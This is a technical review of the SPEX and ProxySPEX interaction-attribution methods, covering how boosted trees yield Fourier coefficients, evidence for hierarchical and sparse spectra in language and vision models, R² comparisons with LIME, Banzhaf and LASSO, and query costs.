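The term "staircase" comes from learning theory. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) showed that a condition of this kind is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer neural network to learn a sparse function by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. If large models also learn complicated interactions by building on simpler ones, their spectra may well be hierarchical. But the theorem covers small networks and what they learn across all inputs, whereas ProxySPEX needs hierarchy in one model's response to masks of a single input.

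### The evidence for hierarchy

Butler and colleagues looked for hierarchy in real spectra using the same SPEX surrogates for film reviews and captioned images as in their sparsity test. The surrogates came from 20 samples, and all had an R² above 0.9. The features of a captioned image are image patches and caption words. The direct subset rate was above 80% at every k they plotted, from 8 to 256, and the staircase rate was close to 100%. The strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as k grew, but they still consider it strong support for their hypothesis. Some decline is unsurprising, since a larger k admits weaker coefficients and a single missing subset disqualifies a group.

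These rates are hard to interpret because the paper gives no baseline. Single features score 1 on every measure as long as the empty set is in Top(k). A model whose output is just a sum of single-word effects, with no interactions, would therefore score 100% on all three measures, provided its average output is large enough to put the empty set in Top(k). For reviews of at least 256 words, even the 256 largest coefficients could belong almost entirely to single words.

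The captioning result is more informative. With at most 85 features, no more than 86 of the 256 largest coefficients can belong to single features or the empty set. The other 170 or more must belong to groups of two or more features, and their scores must average about 70% for the overall rate to reach 80%. So interactions in that task tend to come with their direct subsets.

SPEX may also have missed some of the groups that would have counted against hierarchy. Its decoder fails on a group of five if it misreads even one sign, so a lone high-order coefficient is among the easiest to miss. Requiring R² above 0.9 limits this problem, because the missing coefficients can account for less than a tenth of the variance. As in the sparsity test, it also restricts the evidence to inputs that SPEX explains well. Both models tested are encoders. DistilBERT, a small language model, classified the reviews,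 and CLIP matched images to captions. Butler and colleagues do not report hierarchy rates for the text-generating Llama models in their other experiments.

### From random masks to boosted trees

ProxySPEX first draws random masks and queries the model on each one. Every mask is equally likely, so each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, and a typical mask of a 300-word review keeps about 150 words. The shapiq implementation does this by weighting each mask size by the number of masks of that size.

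With random masks, a user can stop after any number of queries or add more later, whereas with SPEX's designed masks, increasing b by one doubles the number of queries. The trees also learn from the same distribution of masks that the researchers later use to measure R².

Next, ProxySPEX fits gradient boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree is a flow chart. At each split, masks without a given feature go left and masks with it go right, and the number in the leaf at the end of the path is the tree's prediction of f(S). The fitting procedure is greedy, meaning that for every split it tries all the features, chooses the one that reduces the squared error most, and never revisits the choice.

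Boosting combines many such trees. The first tree fits the outputs, the second fits the errors that remain, and so on. Boosting multiplies each tree's prediction by a small number, called the learning rate, so that no tree has too much influence, and sums the results to get the final prediction. This model is the proxy, and querying it takes very little compute.

Butler and colleagues choose the settings by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the masks into five parts, fit the trees to four and test the predictions on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. They try a maximum depth of three, five or unlimited, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 trees, and a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.1. That makes 18 combinations and 90 fits, none of which needs another model query. An earlier version of shapiq scored the combinations by R². The current version uses the LightGBM package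 for boosting by default.

A tree's depth limits the order of the interactions it can produce. A path with three splits involves at most three features, so a tree of depth three cannot produce an interaction among more than three. In SPEX, the researchers set the limit t by hand, but in ProxySPEX cross-validation can choose a deeper tree if it predicts the outputs better. Unlimited depth removes the fixed limit, although each split leaves fewer masks to learn from.

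### Turning a tree into Fourier coefficients

A fitted tree is an explicit formula, so its spectrum can be calculated exactly. The procedure starts at the leaves. A leaf is a constant, and its only coefficient belongs to the empty set. For a split on feature i, let L be the part of the tree for masks that remove i and R the part for masks that keep it. If χ is +1 when the mask removes i and −1 when it keeps i, the tree's prediction is

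t(S) = ((1 + χ)/2) × L(S) + ((1 − χ)/2) × R(S)

One of the two brackets is always 0 and the other is always 1, so the formula selects the correct branch. Multiplying out the brackets gives two rules for every group T in either branch:

coefficient of T = (coefficient in L + coefficient in R)/2

coefficient of T ∪ {i} = (coefficient in L − coefficient in R)/2

*SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* credits this recursion to work by Kushilevitz and Mansour in the early 1990s and uses it to calculate Shapley values faster. ProxySPEX uses the recursion to find interactions.

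For example, a tree might output 1 if the mask keeps both features 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. This tree splits on feature 1 first. Masks that remove feature 1 go to a leaf with the value 0. Masks that keep it reach a split on feature 2, which has leaves of 0 and 1.

| Part of the tree | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch (feature 1 removed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right branch (feature 1 kept, split on feature 2) | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
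| Whole tree | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

In the right branch, the average of the two leaves is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, and half their difference is (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2. Applying the rules again at the top of the tree halves these numbers, which gives 1/4 for ∅ and −1/4 for {2}. Halving them and reversing their signs gives −1/4 for {1} and +1/4 for {1, 2}. For a mask with both features, the parity functions for ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2} are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the four terms add up to 1. For any other mask, they add up to 0.

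The proxy's spectrum is the sum of its trees' spectra. A tree of depth d has at most 4^d coefficients, because it has up to 2^d leaves and each leaf contributes up to 2^d parity terms. The maximum is 64 coefficients at depth three and 1,024 at depth five. For 5,000 trees of depth five, the maximum is about 5 million, but the actual number is lower because the same groups appear in many trees.

ProxySPEX then discards most of the list. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough here too, though the longer film reviews needed more than the image captions. The current version of shapiq keeps the largest coefficients until they account for 95% of the proxy's variance, rather than keeping a fixed number.

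The optional last step re-estimates the remaining coefficients with a regression on the original queries. Butler and colleagues keep the result if it lowers the cross-validation error. The regression has about 200 unknowns, far fewer than if it included every group. It can correct a coefficient that the trees underestimated, but it can't add a group that they missed. The version in shapiq uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, and it skips the refit only when the trees produced no more coefficients than there are features.

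The result is a surrogate of the same form as SPEX's, so the same formulas convert it into Shapley values or interaction indices. By default, shapiq performs such a conversion and reports only single features and pairs, so a user who wants larger groups has to raise the maximum order. The extraction is exact, so it preserves any errors in the trees. Thies and colleagues address this problem in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*.

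### How much of the hierarchy comes from the parity basis

In the parity basis, an AND of any number of inputs has a non-zero coefficient for every subset of those inputs, as the AND tree above does for {1, 2}. Some of the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues measured may therefore come from the choice of parity functions and not from the model, a possibility they do not discuss.

Suppose a model's score rises by 1 only if the prompt contains all five sentences of a proof. The effect doesn't build up in stages, since including four of the sentences is no better than including none. But the parity spectrum contains all 32 subsets of the five sentences, with equal magnitudes, so at k = 32 the model scores 100% on all three measures of hierarchy. Described with AND functions, the same model has one coefficient, for the full group of five, and at k = 1 all three rates are 0.

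Conversely, a single parity function of five features has no hierarchy in the parity basis but does in the AND basis. There, each subset R of the five features has coefficient (−2)^|R|, so all 32 coefficients are nonzero.

This makes no difference to the algorithm, because ProxySPEX only needs a structure that its trees can find, and they can find ANDs. But someone who reads the surrogate as a description of the model can't conclude from large Fourier coefficients for two words and for the pair that either word has an effect without the other. The AND coefficients are better for checking this. In the earlier example they were −1 for "never", −1 for "fails" and +3 for the pair, so each word lowers the score when it appears without the other.

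Butler and colleagues report the three rates only for Fourier coefficients. Recalculating them for the AND coefficients of the same surrogates would need no new queries, but converting to ANDs amplifies errors and could make small coefficients unreliable.

### Why boosted trees find these groups

The greedy procedure chooses a feature only if keeping or removing it changes the average output among the masks at that point in the tree. At the first split, keeping feature 2 changes the average by −2F({2}), its Banzhaf value. After a split on feature 1, the change becomes −2(F({2}) − F({1, 2})) among masks that keep feature 1 and −2(F({2}) + F({1, 2})) among the others. The pair's coefficient is now part of a single-feature effect, which the next split can use. For "never" and "fails", the average effect of +0.5 becomes +2 in one branch and −1 in the other.

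An AND of five features shows how this works over several splits. Its 31 non-empty coefficients are equal in size, so before any split each feature explains 1/31 of the variance. After the tree splits on one feature, the function on the masks that keep it is an AND of the other four, each of which explains 1/15. Further splits raise the share to 1/7, 1/3 and then 1. Every split halves the number of masks, but each remaining feature explains a larger share of the variance among them.

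Butler and colleagues cite a proof by Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian that greedy trees effectively learn staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Real inputs usually contain several such structures, and a single tree represents their sum inefficiently. Suppose f is a function of features 1, 2 and 3 plus another function of features 3, 4 and 5. One tree has to split on all five features along every path to represent f, which takes up to 32 leaves. Two trees can represent it with eight leaves each. For ten triples with no features in common, a single tree takes up to about a billion leaves, while ten trees take 80 in total.

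A single tree would run out of data long before that. Halving 5,000 masks 12 times leaves about one per branch, so no path can test much more than a dozen features. Every tree in a random forest has this problem, since the forest fits each one independently to all of f on a random resample of the data. It then averages the predictions, but if none of the trees can represent the sum, the average usually can't represent it well either. In boosting, each new tree starts again with all the masks and fits only what the earlier trees left unexplained, so one tree can deal with features 1, 2 and 3, and a later one with 3, 4 and 5.

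Butler and colleagues support this explanation with two earlier papers, one on why trees struggle with sums and one on an algorithm that separates a sum's terms. Agarwal and Yu, who worked on ProxySPEX, co-wrote both. The explanation also applies to the shapiq library, which issues a warning and fits a single decision tree if the requested boosting package is missing. That tree is likely to be a much poorer proxy for an input with many separate interactions.

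### Four proxies and the synthetic peak

Butler and colleagues compared boosted trees with three other proxies: LASSO, a random forest, and a neural network with one to three hidden layers, each a quarter as wide as the input. They tested all four on the film reviews and on an artificial function with a complete hierarchy. For the function, they drew ten random groups of five features and gave every subset of each group a random coefficient between −1 and 1. Boosted trees were far more faithful than all three alternatives on both tests.

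The artificial function suits trees by design, so the film reviews are better evidence. But that comparison covers only one dataset and one small classifier, and the ranking could differ for long prompts to a large model.

A second artificial function, the "synthetic peak", removes the hierarchy. It also has ten random groups of five, but only the full groups have coefficients. Its spectrum is much sparser, with ten terms instead of up to 311, yet boosted trees did badly on it.

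The reason is that no single feature, pair, triple or group of four changes the average output. In the AND of five, the first feature explained 1/31 of the variance, but here it explains none. The fifth member of a group has a visible effect only after a tree has split on the other four. Until then, the greedy procedure chooses features based on chance patterns in the sample. If a path picked four features at random from 100, the probability that all four belonged to the same group, out of the ten, would be about 1 in 78,000. Even then, only about 310 of 5,000 masks would remain on that path to reveal the fifth feature's effect.

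LASSO can't do better than predict the mean on this function, because all the single-feature coefficients are zero. ProxySPEX fails because the function lacks hierarchy. SPEX was not part of the comparison, but it should recover the function easily because sparsity is sufficient for it here. Ten coefficients rarely share any of its 256 bins, and with no small coefficients to interfere, the signs would all be correct.

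It's hard to imagine a text in which five words matter only through whether an odd or even number of them is present, but a double negative comes close for two words. Suppose the review sentence scored +1 with both "never" and "fails", +1 with neither, and −1 with just one of them. The pair would then have a coefficient of 1 and each word a coefficient of 0, so a first split on either word wouldn't reduce the error. In the rounded example, the sentence with neither word scored 0, which is enough to give each word a coefficient of −1/4. Even with a perfectly balanced pair, boosted trees have a reasonable chance of success, because once a tree splits on either word for any reason, splitting on the other reduces the error. That chance shrinks quickly as the group gets larger.

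As with SPEX, a low R² isn't enough to identify the cause of the poor fit. The spectrum may lack hierarchy, or there may have been too few masks. More random masks help in the second case but do little for isolated groups of five. Butler and colleagues suggest using other proxy models and adaptive masks to make the method more efficient. Either could also help find interactions that boosted trees miss.

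## How well the recovered interactions reconstruct the output

The evidence for SPEX and ProxySPEX is their R² on unseen masks, measured on four datasets, three of which appear in both papers.

Sentiment consists mostly of film reviews from IMDb. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting things mentioned in a paragraph. MS-COCO pairs photographs with captions, and only the ProxySPEX experiments use it. The value function for MS-COCO is a contrastive loss, which measures how well the CLIP model matches an image to its own caption among other image-caption pairs.

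| Experiments | Dataset | Features | n | Model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX | Sentiment | words | 8–2,047 | DistilBERT | 160 |
| SPEX | HotpotQA | sentences | 8–127 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 100 |
| SPEX | DROP | words | 32–1,023 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 100 |
| ProxySPEX | Sentiment | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT | 20 |
| ProxySPEX | HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50 |
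| ProxySPEX | DROP | words | 256–512 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50 |
| ProxySPEX | MS-COCO | 48 image patches plus caption words | 60–85 | CLIP-ViT-B/32 | 50 |

Two rows list alternative models because the ProxySPEX paper is inconsistent. Butler and colleagues name a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for each question-answering task in the main text, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, compressed to 8-bit numbers, for both in the appendix. The appendix describes these tasks in nearly the same words as the SPEX paper, so the mention of the smaller model may have been carried over from there. Either way, no language model in these tests has more than about 8 billion parameters.

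### SPEX against older methods

Kang and colleagues ran SPEX with b = 8 and averaged R² over the inputs in each length group. The table compares SPEX with LIME, the Banzhaf value and the highest-order Faith-Banzhaf index they could compute. The gain is SPEX's R² minus that of the better marginal method, LIME or the Banzhaf value, in points (hundredths of R²).

| Dataset | n | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | Faith-Banzhaf (order) | Gain in points | Coefficients in surrogate |
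|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 (4) | 16 | 370 |
| Sentiment | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 (3) | 22 | 209 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 (2) | 25 | 150 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | 21 | 118 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | – | 19 | 114 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | – | 14 | 100 |
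| Sentiment | 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | – | 12 | 86 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | – | 12 | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 (2) | 29 | 77 |
| DROP | 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | 21 | 56 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | – | 24 | 59 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | – | 4 | 57 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | – | 7 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.84 (4) | 49 | 108 |
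| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.72 (3) | 18 | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 (2) | 12 | 79 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | – | 10 | 73 |

SPEX outperforms both marginal methods in every group. In their abstract, Kang and colleagues report an advantage of up to 20% on large inputs, without saying whether they mean points or relative improvement. The largest gains exceed 20 on either reading. In the ten groups with at least 64 features, where they could not run any interaction index, the gain ranges from 4 to 24 points and averages 14. The relative gain ranges from 9% (0.48 against 0.44) to 70% (0.51 against 0.30). For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX scores 0.71 against 0.59, a gain of 12 points or 20%.

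The gain also depends on the task and the length of the input. On reviews, it peaks at 32 to 63 words and then halves, mainly because SPEX gets worse, while the marginal methods lose only a few points. On HotpotQA, it drops from 49 points to 10. On DROP, it has no steady trend, with 24 points at 128 to 255 words and 4 in the next length group. Each average covers about 20 to 25 inputs. Testing on 10,000 masks gives a precise R² for each input, but the table does not show how much R² varies between inputs. The 4-point gain on DROP, averaged over some 20 paragraphs, is therefore weak evidence that SPEX does better at that length.

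On short inputs, Faith-Banzhaf, an index that lists every group, does about as well as SPEX. The fourth-order version ties with SPEX on the shortest reviews and is 3 points behind on the shortest HotpotQA inputs. The third-order version is slightly ahead of SPEX on reviews of 16 to 31 words and 5 points ahead on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences. Kang and colleagues describe SPEX as comparable to the best Faith-Banzhaf fit at these sizes, which matches these results. In their caption to the graph for reviews, they also say that SPEX is uniformly ahead of all baselines, which isn't quite true at 16 to 31 words.

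The score of 0.87 on the shortest HotpotQA inputs is lower than it needed to be. An input of 14 sentences has 16,384 masks, fewer than SPEX's budget of 21,504 queries, so here too evaluating every mask would have used fewer queries and given an exact result.

### How much of the variance belongs to larger groups

The Faith-Banzhaf scores also roughly indicate how large the important groups are. Over uniformly random masks, the best approximation of order d keeps the Fourier coefficients of all groups of up to d features and drops the others. Kang and colleagues derive this from Parseval's identity, by which the average squared error over all masks equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. The R² of the Banzhaf value therefore estimates the share of the variance that comes from single features, and the increase in R² with each further order estimates the share from groups of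 that size.

| Inputs | Single features | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 84% | 12% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Sentiment, 16–31 words | 75% | 18% | 5% | – | 2% |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 68% | 22% | – | – | 10% |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 25% | 14% | 7% | 16% |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 49% | 17% | 6% | – | 28% |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 45% | 14% | – | – | 41% |
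| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 24% | – | – | 47% |

The remainder is the variance that the highest-order fit did not predict. It somewhat overstates the share due to larger groups, because it also includes the estimation error from fitting thousands of unknowns to about 20,000 masks. That error is small in the two rows for the shortest inputs, where even the fourth-order fit has fewer than 2,000 unknowns.

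Reviews match the assumptions of SPEX best. Single words account for most of the variance and pairs for most of the rest. The two question-answering tasks match them less well. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, a third-order fit explains only 77% of the variance, so more than a fifth comes from groups of four or more sentences. According to Kang and colleagues, no HotpotQA question in their tests requires more than three sentences to answer, so the model's response to missing sentences is more complicated than the logic of the question.

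DROP is the hardest case. On passages of 32 to 63 words, single words and pairs account for 53% of the variance. SPEX can use groups of up to five words but explains only 5 percentage points more. The remaining 42% must come from groups of more than five words, from many small coefficients, or from both, and R² doesn't show which.

### ProxySPEX against LASSO

Butler and colleagues varied the number of queries from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n and tested every surrogate on 1,000 masks. They report that ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average across the datasets. It's again unclear whether these are percentage points or relative improvements. Kang and colleagues' marginal methods scored 0.62 on reviews of similar length. A 20% gain over that score would give an R² of 0.74 if it were relative and 0.82 if it were in points. Butler and colleagues plot their results as curves and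 don't give a table, so readers can only estimate the figures for each dataset.

With more queries, LASSO levels off while ProxySPEX keeps improving. We would expect this from the variance shares above, since only LASSO is limited to the share that belongs to single features.

The two papers differ on how SPEX compares with linear methods when queries are scarce. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX often still outperformed linear and second-order fits with b = 4, which uses a sixteenth as many queries as b = 8. Butler and colleagues found SPEX competitive with LASSO only at their larger budgets. Even those budgets were smaller than the ones used for the SPEX scores in the table above, so the table shows how SPEX performs when queries are plentiful. For an input with 100 sentences, the largest ProxySPEX budget is about 5,300 queries, while SPEX with b = 8 makes 31,488.

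### What the score measures

SHAP does very badly in these tests. On reviews, its R² falls from 0.62 for the shortest group to −17.31 for the longest, where always predicting the average output would be far more accurate. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, because Shapley values have to add up to the output on the full input but are not required to predict the output on a masked one.

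Exact Shapley values can reconstruct the output poorly. If the output is an AND of five features, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/5. Adding the values of the features a mask keeps correctly predicts 0 for the empty mask and 1 for the full one. But for a mask that keeps three features, the sum is 0.6, while the true output is 0. Over all 32 masks, these predictions have an R² of about −7.9. The best linear fit has an R² of 5/31, or about 0.16.

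Some of the negative scores probably still reflect failed estimates. The Shapley-Taylor index, another extension of Shapley values to groups, had an R² of 0.46 at order two on reviews of 16 to 31 words and −710.85 at order three. A different aim can hardly explain so large a drop, which looks more like the result of too little data. Kang and colleagues did not separate the two causes. LIME, Banzhaf values and LASSO are fairer baselines than SHAP because all three directly fit the model's outputs on masked inputs.

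Butler and colleagues chose R² because a surrogate with a high R² must have accurate Fourier coefficients, which again follows from Parseval's identity. Since the surrogate can be converted into the other measures, one R² score reflects the quality of many explanations.

A higher R² puts a tighter limit on the error in each coefficient. At an R² of 0.95, the squared errors of all coefficients sum to 5% of the variance, so no coefficient can be wrong by more than 0.22 standard deviations of f. At 0.71, the score for the longest reviews, the limit is 0.54 standard deviations, and the surrogate could in principle omit one interaction that accounts for 29% of the variance.

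A more serious limitation is that nearly all the masks used to compute the score keep about half the words. A random mask of a 300-word text keeps 150 words on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a sample of 10,000 masks would rarely include one that keeps more than 190. Someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer is usually asking about the full text, or the text with a few words changed. A mask that removes ten words lies 16 standard deviations from the average. If a model changed its answer only when at least 250 of the 300 words were present, this test would miss the change, and a surrogate could score 1 while being wrong about the full text.

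The problem is smaller for short inputs. With eight words, 9 of the 256 masks remove at most one word, so the score gives some weight to the model's behaviour near the original input.

Removing half the input does make redundancy easier to detect, though. If two documents in a long prompt are redundant, the model fails only when both are missing. A uniformly random mask removes both a quarter of the time. A mask that removed only 10 of 300 documents would remove both about one time in a thousand, so an explainer would need far more queries to notice that either document mattered. Uniform masks also make the parity functions orthogonal, which the SPEX decoder depends on. Both papers test the effect of removing the few features a method ranks highest, but neither reports R² separately for masks that keep 50%, 90% and 99% of the input, which would be a better test of a surrogate.

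About half the words in a typical masked review are placeholders, so these reviews also differ greatly from the text the models normally process. A classifier may respond to the placeholders themselves, and the surrogate's coefficients then include that response.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that every way of masking has weaknesses. Filling image patches with zeros or average values adds uniform black or grey areas that the model may treat as information, and blurring leaves coarse shapes and colours behind. These objections apply to the image experiments with SPEX and ProxySPEX, which used blurring and blank patches. For text, Qin and colleagues consider a mask token free of such artefacts, which seems too optimistic when half the words in a sentence are mask tokens. Neither the SPEX nor the ProxySPEX paper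 reports whether the same interactions appear with a different placeholder, although checking this would need no new method.

### How sparse the spectra are

The most direct evidence for sparsity in long inputs is the number of coefficients in the SPEX surrogates, which averages from 36 for the longest DROP passages to 370 for the shortest reviews. Kang and colleagues emphasise that this is only around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the spectrum, but the percentage is so small mostly because the spectrum has 2ⁿ coefficients. Any list short enough to store would be a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰ coefficients, whether or not the model's spectrum was sparse.

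For reviews of 128 words or more, the average surrogate has fewer terms than the review has words. For the longest reviews, 82 terms predict the output better than a Banzhaf fit that scores each of more than 1,000 words. A small fraction of the spectrum's coefficients therefore accounts for much of the variance in the output.

The coefficients that SPEX didn't recover may still matter. As reviews get longer, the surrogates have fewer coefficients and their R² falls from 1.00 to 0.71. This seems more likely to be because noise in SPEX's bins hides small coefficients than because a classifier's response to 1,500 words is simpler than its response to 20. If the missing 29% of the variance came from 1,000 coefficients of equal size, each would account for about 0.03%, which is less than the noise of about 0.11% in each bin, so SPEX would miss nearly all of them. The table therefore counts only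 the coefficients that SPEX could recover with b = 8, and the number that matter may be much larger.

The surrogates for the shortest reviews are hardly sparse, with an average of 37% of all possible coefficients. Many of these coefficients may be tiny, since single words and pairs of words explain 96% of the variance.

Two studies from 2026 measured sparsity on newer language models, using AND and OR functions instead of parities to describe f. An OR interaction adds its effect when a mask keeps at least one word of a group. Qin and colleagues studied 50 open models, including several from the Qwen3 family, to find out why small changes to a prompt's format alter the answer. In their worked example, the features are the 13 words of a multiple-choice question and its options. They evaluated all 8,192 masks and calculated 16,384 interactions, half ANDs and half ORs. The strongest 3% to 5%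 were enough to match the model's outputs closely on every mask.

That is roughly 490 to 820 interactions, which is few compared with 16,384 but not compared with 8,192 outputs. Qin and colleagues prove that the full set of interactions always matches the model perfectly, but this follows from algebra and would hold for random numbers too. Only the match with the short list is evidence of sparsity, and they judge that match from a graph.

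The second study, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), is about supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a model on example answers. They used 20 inputs to extract interactions from Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In every combination of model and dataset, a few interactions were strong and the great majority were close to zero. The researchers used selected words from each prompt as features, and they write that fewer than ten salient pieces of text are often enough to explain a prediction. Ten features give 1,024 masks, so it is practical to evaluate them all.

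Zhang and colleagues summarise a proof by Ren and colleagues that such interactions must be sparse under three conditions. The model must have no interactions of very high order, its average confidence must not fall as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence must not drop too quickly as more of the input is hidden. These conditions are plausible for a classifier that handles gaps in a text well. But the first assumes much of what SPEX relies on, and Zhang and colleagues argue for the conditions in general terms instead of testing each on their models.

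These results carry over to SPEX and ProxySPEX only in part. The method behind both studies splits each output into an AND part and an OR part and chooses the split that makes the interactions sparsest for that input, so some of the sparsity comes from the fitting procedure. Converting to parities also multiplies the number of terms, though the Fourier spectrum is still fairly sparse if the strong interactions involve few words. But Qin and colleagues found strong interactions of all sizes, including some that involve more than two-thirds of the words in the input. Interactions that large would violate the assumption that large coefficients belong to small groups.

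The large interactions were also the least stable. Qin and colleagues changed details of the prompt template, such as letter case and separators, without changing the question. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions in their case studies reversed sign or changed considerably in size. A short list of interactions can therefore reproduce the outputs for one exact prompt but apply poorly to the same question in a slightly different format.

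Both 2026 studies mention SPEX and ProxySPEX as ways to reduce the computation needed to find interactions, but they calculated their own interactions by evaluating every mask. They therefore extend the evidence for sparsity to newer models, but not to inputs with hundreds of features.

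## What the queries cost

For a large model, queries take up most of the computation needed for an explanation. The remaining work in SPEX and ProxySPEX runs on an ordinary computer, although ProxySPEX requires more of it.

### Counting the queries SPEX makes

SPEX draws C random matrices, makes 2^b masks from each, and repeats each set of masks once without a shift and once under each of p shifts. The number of queries is therefore at most

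C × (p + 1) × 2^b

For 100 features, with C = 3, b = 8 and the 40 shifts that the BCH code needs at this length, the formula gives 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 queries. This is an upper limit because some masks occur more than once. For instance, all three matrices use the same shifts, so a mask that consists of a shift alone occurs three times. Kang and colleagues find that on long inputs the true number is nearly always very close to the limit.

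The number of queries depends much more on b than on the length of the input. At b = 8, it ranges from 16,128 for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for inputs of up to 1,992 features. Going from 100 features to 1,000 adds only 37%, because p grows with the logarithm of n. Reducing b to 6 divides these counts by 4, and reducing b to 4 divides them by 16, which leaves between 1,008 and 2,688 queries. But a smaller b also means fewer bins, so more of the large coefficients collide.

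Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features and groups of up to five, over a third fewer than the exact count. They may have used the approximation C × 2^b × t log n, which gives about 25,500 queries with a base-2 logarithm and 17,700 with a natural one.

The computation after the queries grows at a different rate. Kang and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly s × d × n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a spectrum with s large coefficients on groups of up to d features. The number of bins must be roughly proportional to s, the code must correct about d errors, and processing one bin takes about n × d × log n steps. For 1,000 features at b = 8, one pass through all the bins takes roughly 50 million steps, which the Chase decoder multiplies by a constant. Methods that list every group take at least on the order of n^d steps. Kang and colleagues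 could not compute the Shapley-Taylor index within thirty minutes on HotpotQA or DROP, even for short inputs.

Fifty million steps is very little compared with the computation the queries require. One forward pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over 1,000 tokens takes about 16 trillion operations, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

### The budget for ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX works with any number of random masks, so the user can choose how many queries to make. Butler and colleagues used α × n × log₂ n queries, with α equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8. The table compares these counts with those for SPEX, rounding the ProxySPEX figures to the nearest hundred.

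| Features | SPEX, b = 4 | SPEX, b = 6 | SPEX, b = 8 | ProxySPEX, α = 2 | ProxySPEX, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 | 700 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| 300 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 | 4,900 | 19,700 |
| 500 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 | 9,000 | 35,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 | 19,900 | 79,700 |

The rule is loosely based on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. In that theory, the number of measurements needed grows with the product of the number of non-zero coefficients and the logarithm of the number of candidates. Butler and colleagues assume that the number of non-zero coefficients is proportional to n. There are about n^d candidate groups of up to d features, and the logarithm of n^d is d log n. The product is therefore proportional to n log n, with d absorbed into α.

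Butler and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds do not directly apply. The theory covers regressions that include every candidate, whereas boosted trees build their groups one split at a time. Nobody has shown that the number of large coefficients grows in proportion to n. The rule is a reasonable way to compare inputs of different lengths, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular α is enough.

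The number of queries also grows at different rates for the two methods. With α = 8, ProxySPEX makes a sixth as many queries as SPEX with b = 8 at 100 features, about the same number at 540, and almost twice as many at 1,000. Part of this difference comes from fixing b, which gives SPEX the same number of bins however long the input is, and its R² falls as reviews get longer. If the number of large coefficients grows with n, SPEX needs more bins for longer inputs and loses its apparent advantage. The text inputs in the ProxySPEX experiments had at most 512 features, so they don't show which method needs fewer queries for a document of several thousand words.

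### Ten times fewer queries

The claim that ProxySPEX reaches the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth as many queries comes from two tasks, classifying film reviews with DistilBERT and matching images to captions with CLIP, for which Butler and colleagues plotted R² against the number of queries. Their abstract mentions the tenfold reduction alongside results from all four datasets, but they do not report how many queries SPEX would need to match ProxySPEX on HotpotQA and DROP, the two tasks with text-generating models.

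They also don't give an R² in the text at which the factor of ten applies, and the ratio can change with the R² chosen. For captions, SPEX makes 27,648 queries at b = 8. A tenth of that is about 2,800, which is within the range of ProxySPEX budgets they tested. For a 300-word review, SPEX makes 35,328 queries at the same b, and a tenth of that is about 3,500, less than the ProxySPEX budget of 4,900 at α = 2. A factor of ten for a review of that length therefore requires either a smaller α for ProxySPEX or a b of at least 9 for SPEX. The ratio is also imprecise because SPEX's query count doubles each time b increases by one, with no settings in between unless one changes C or the code.

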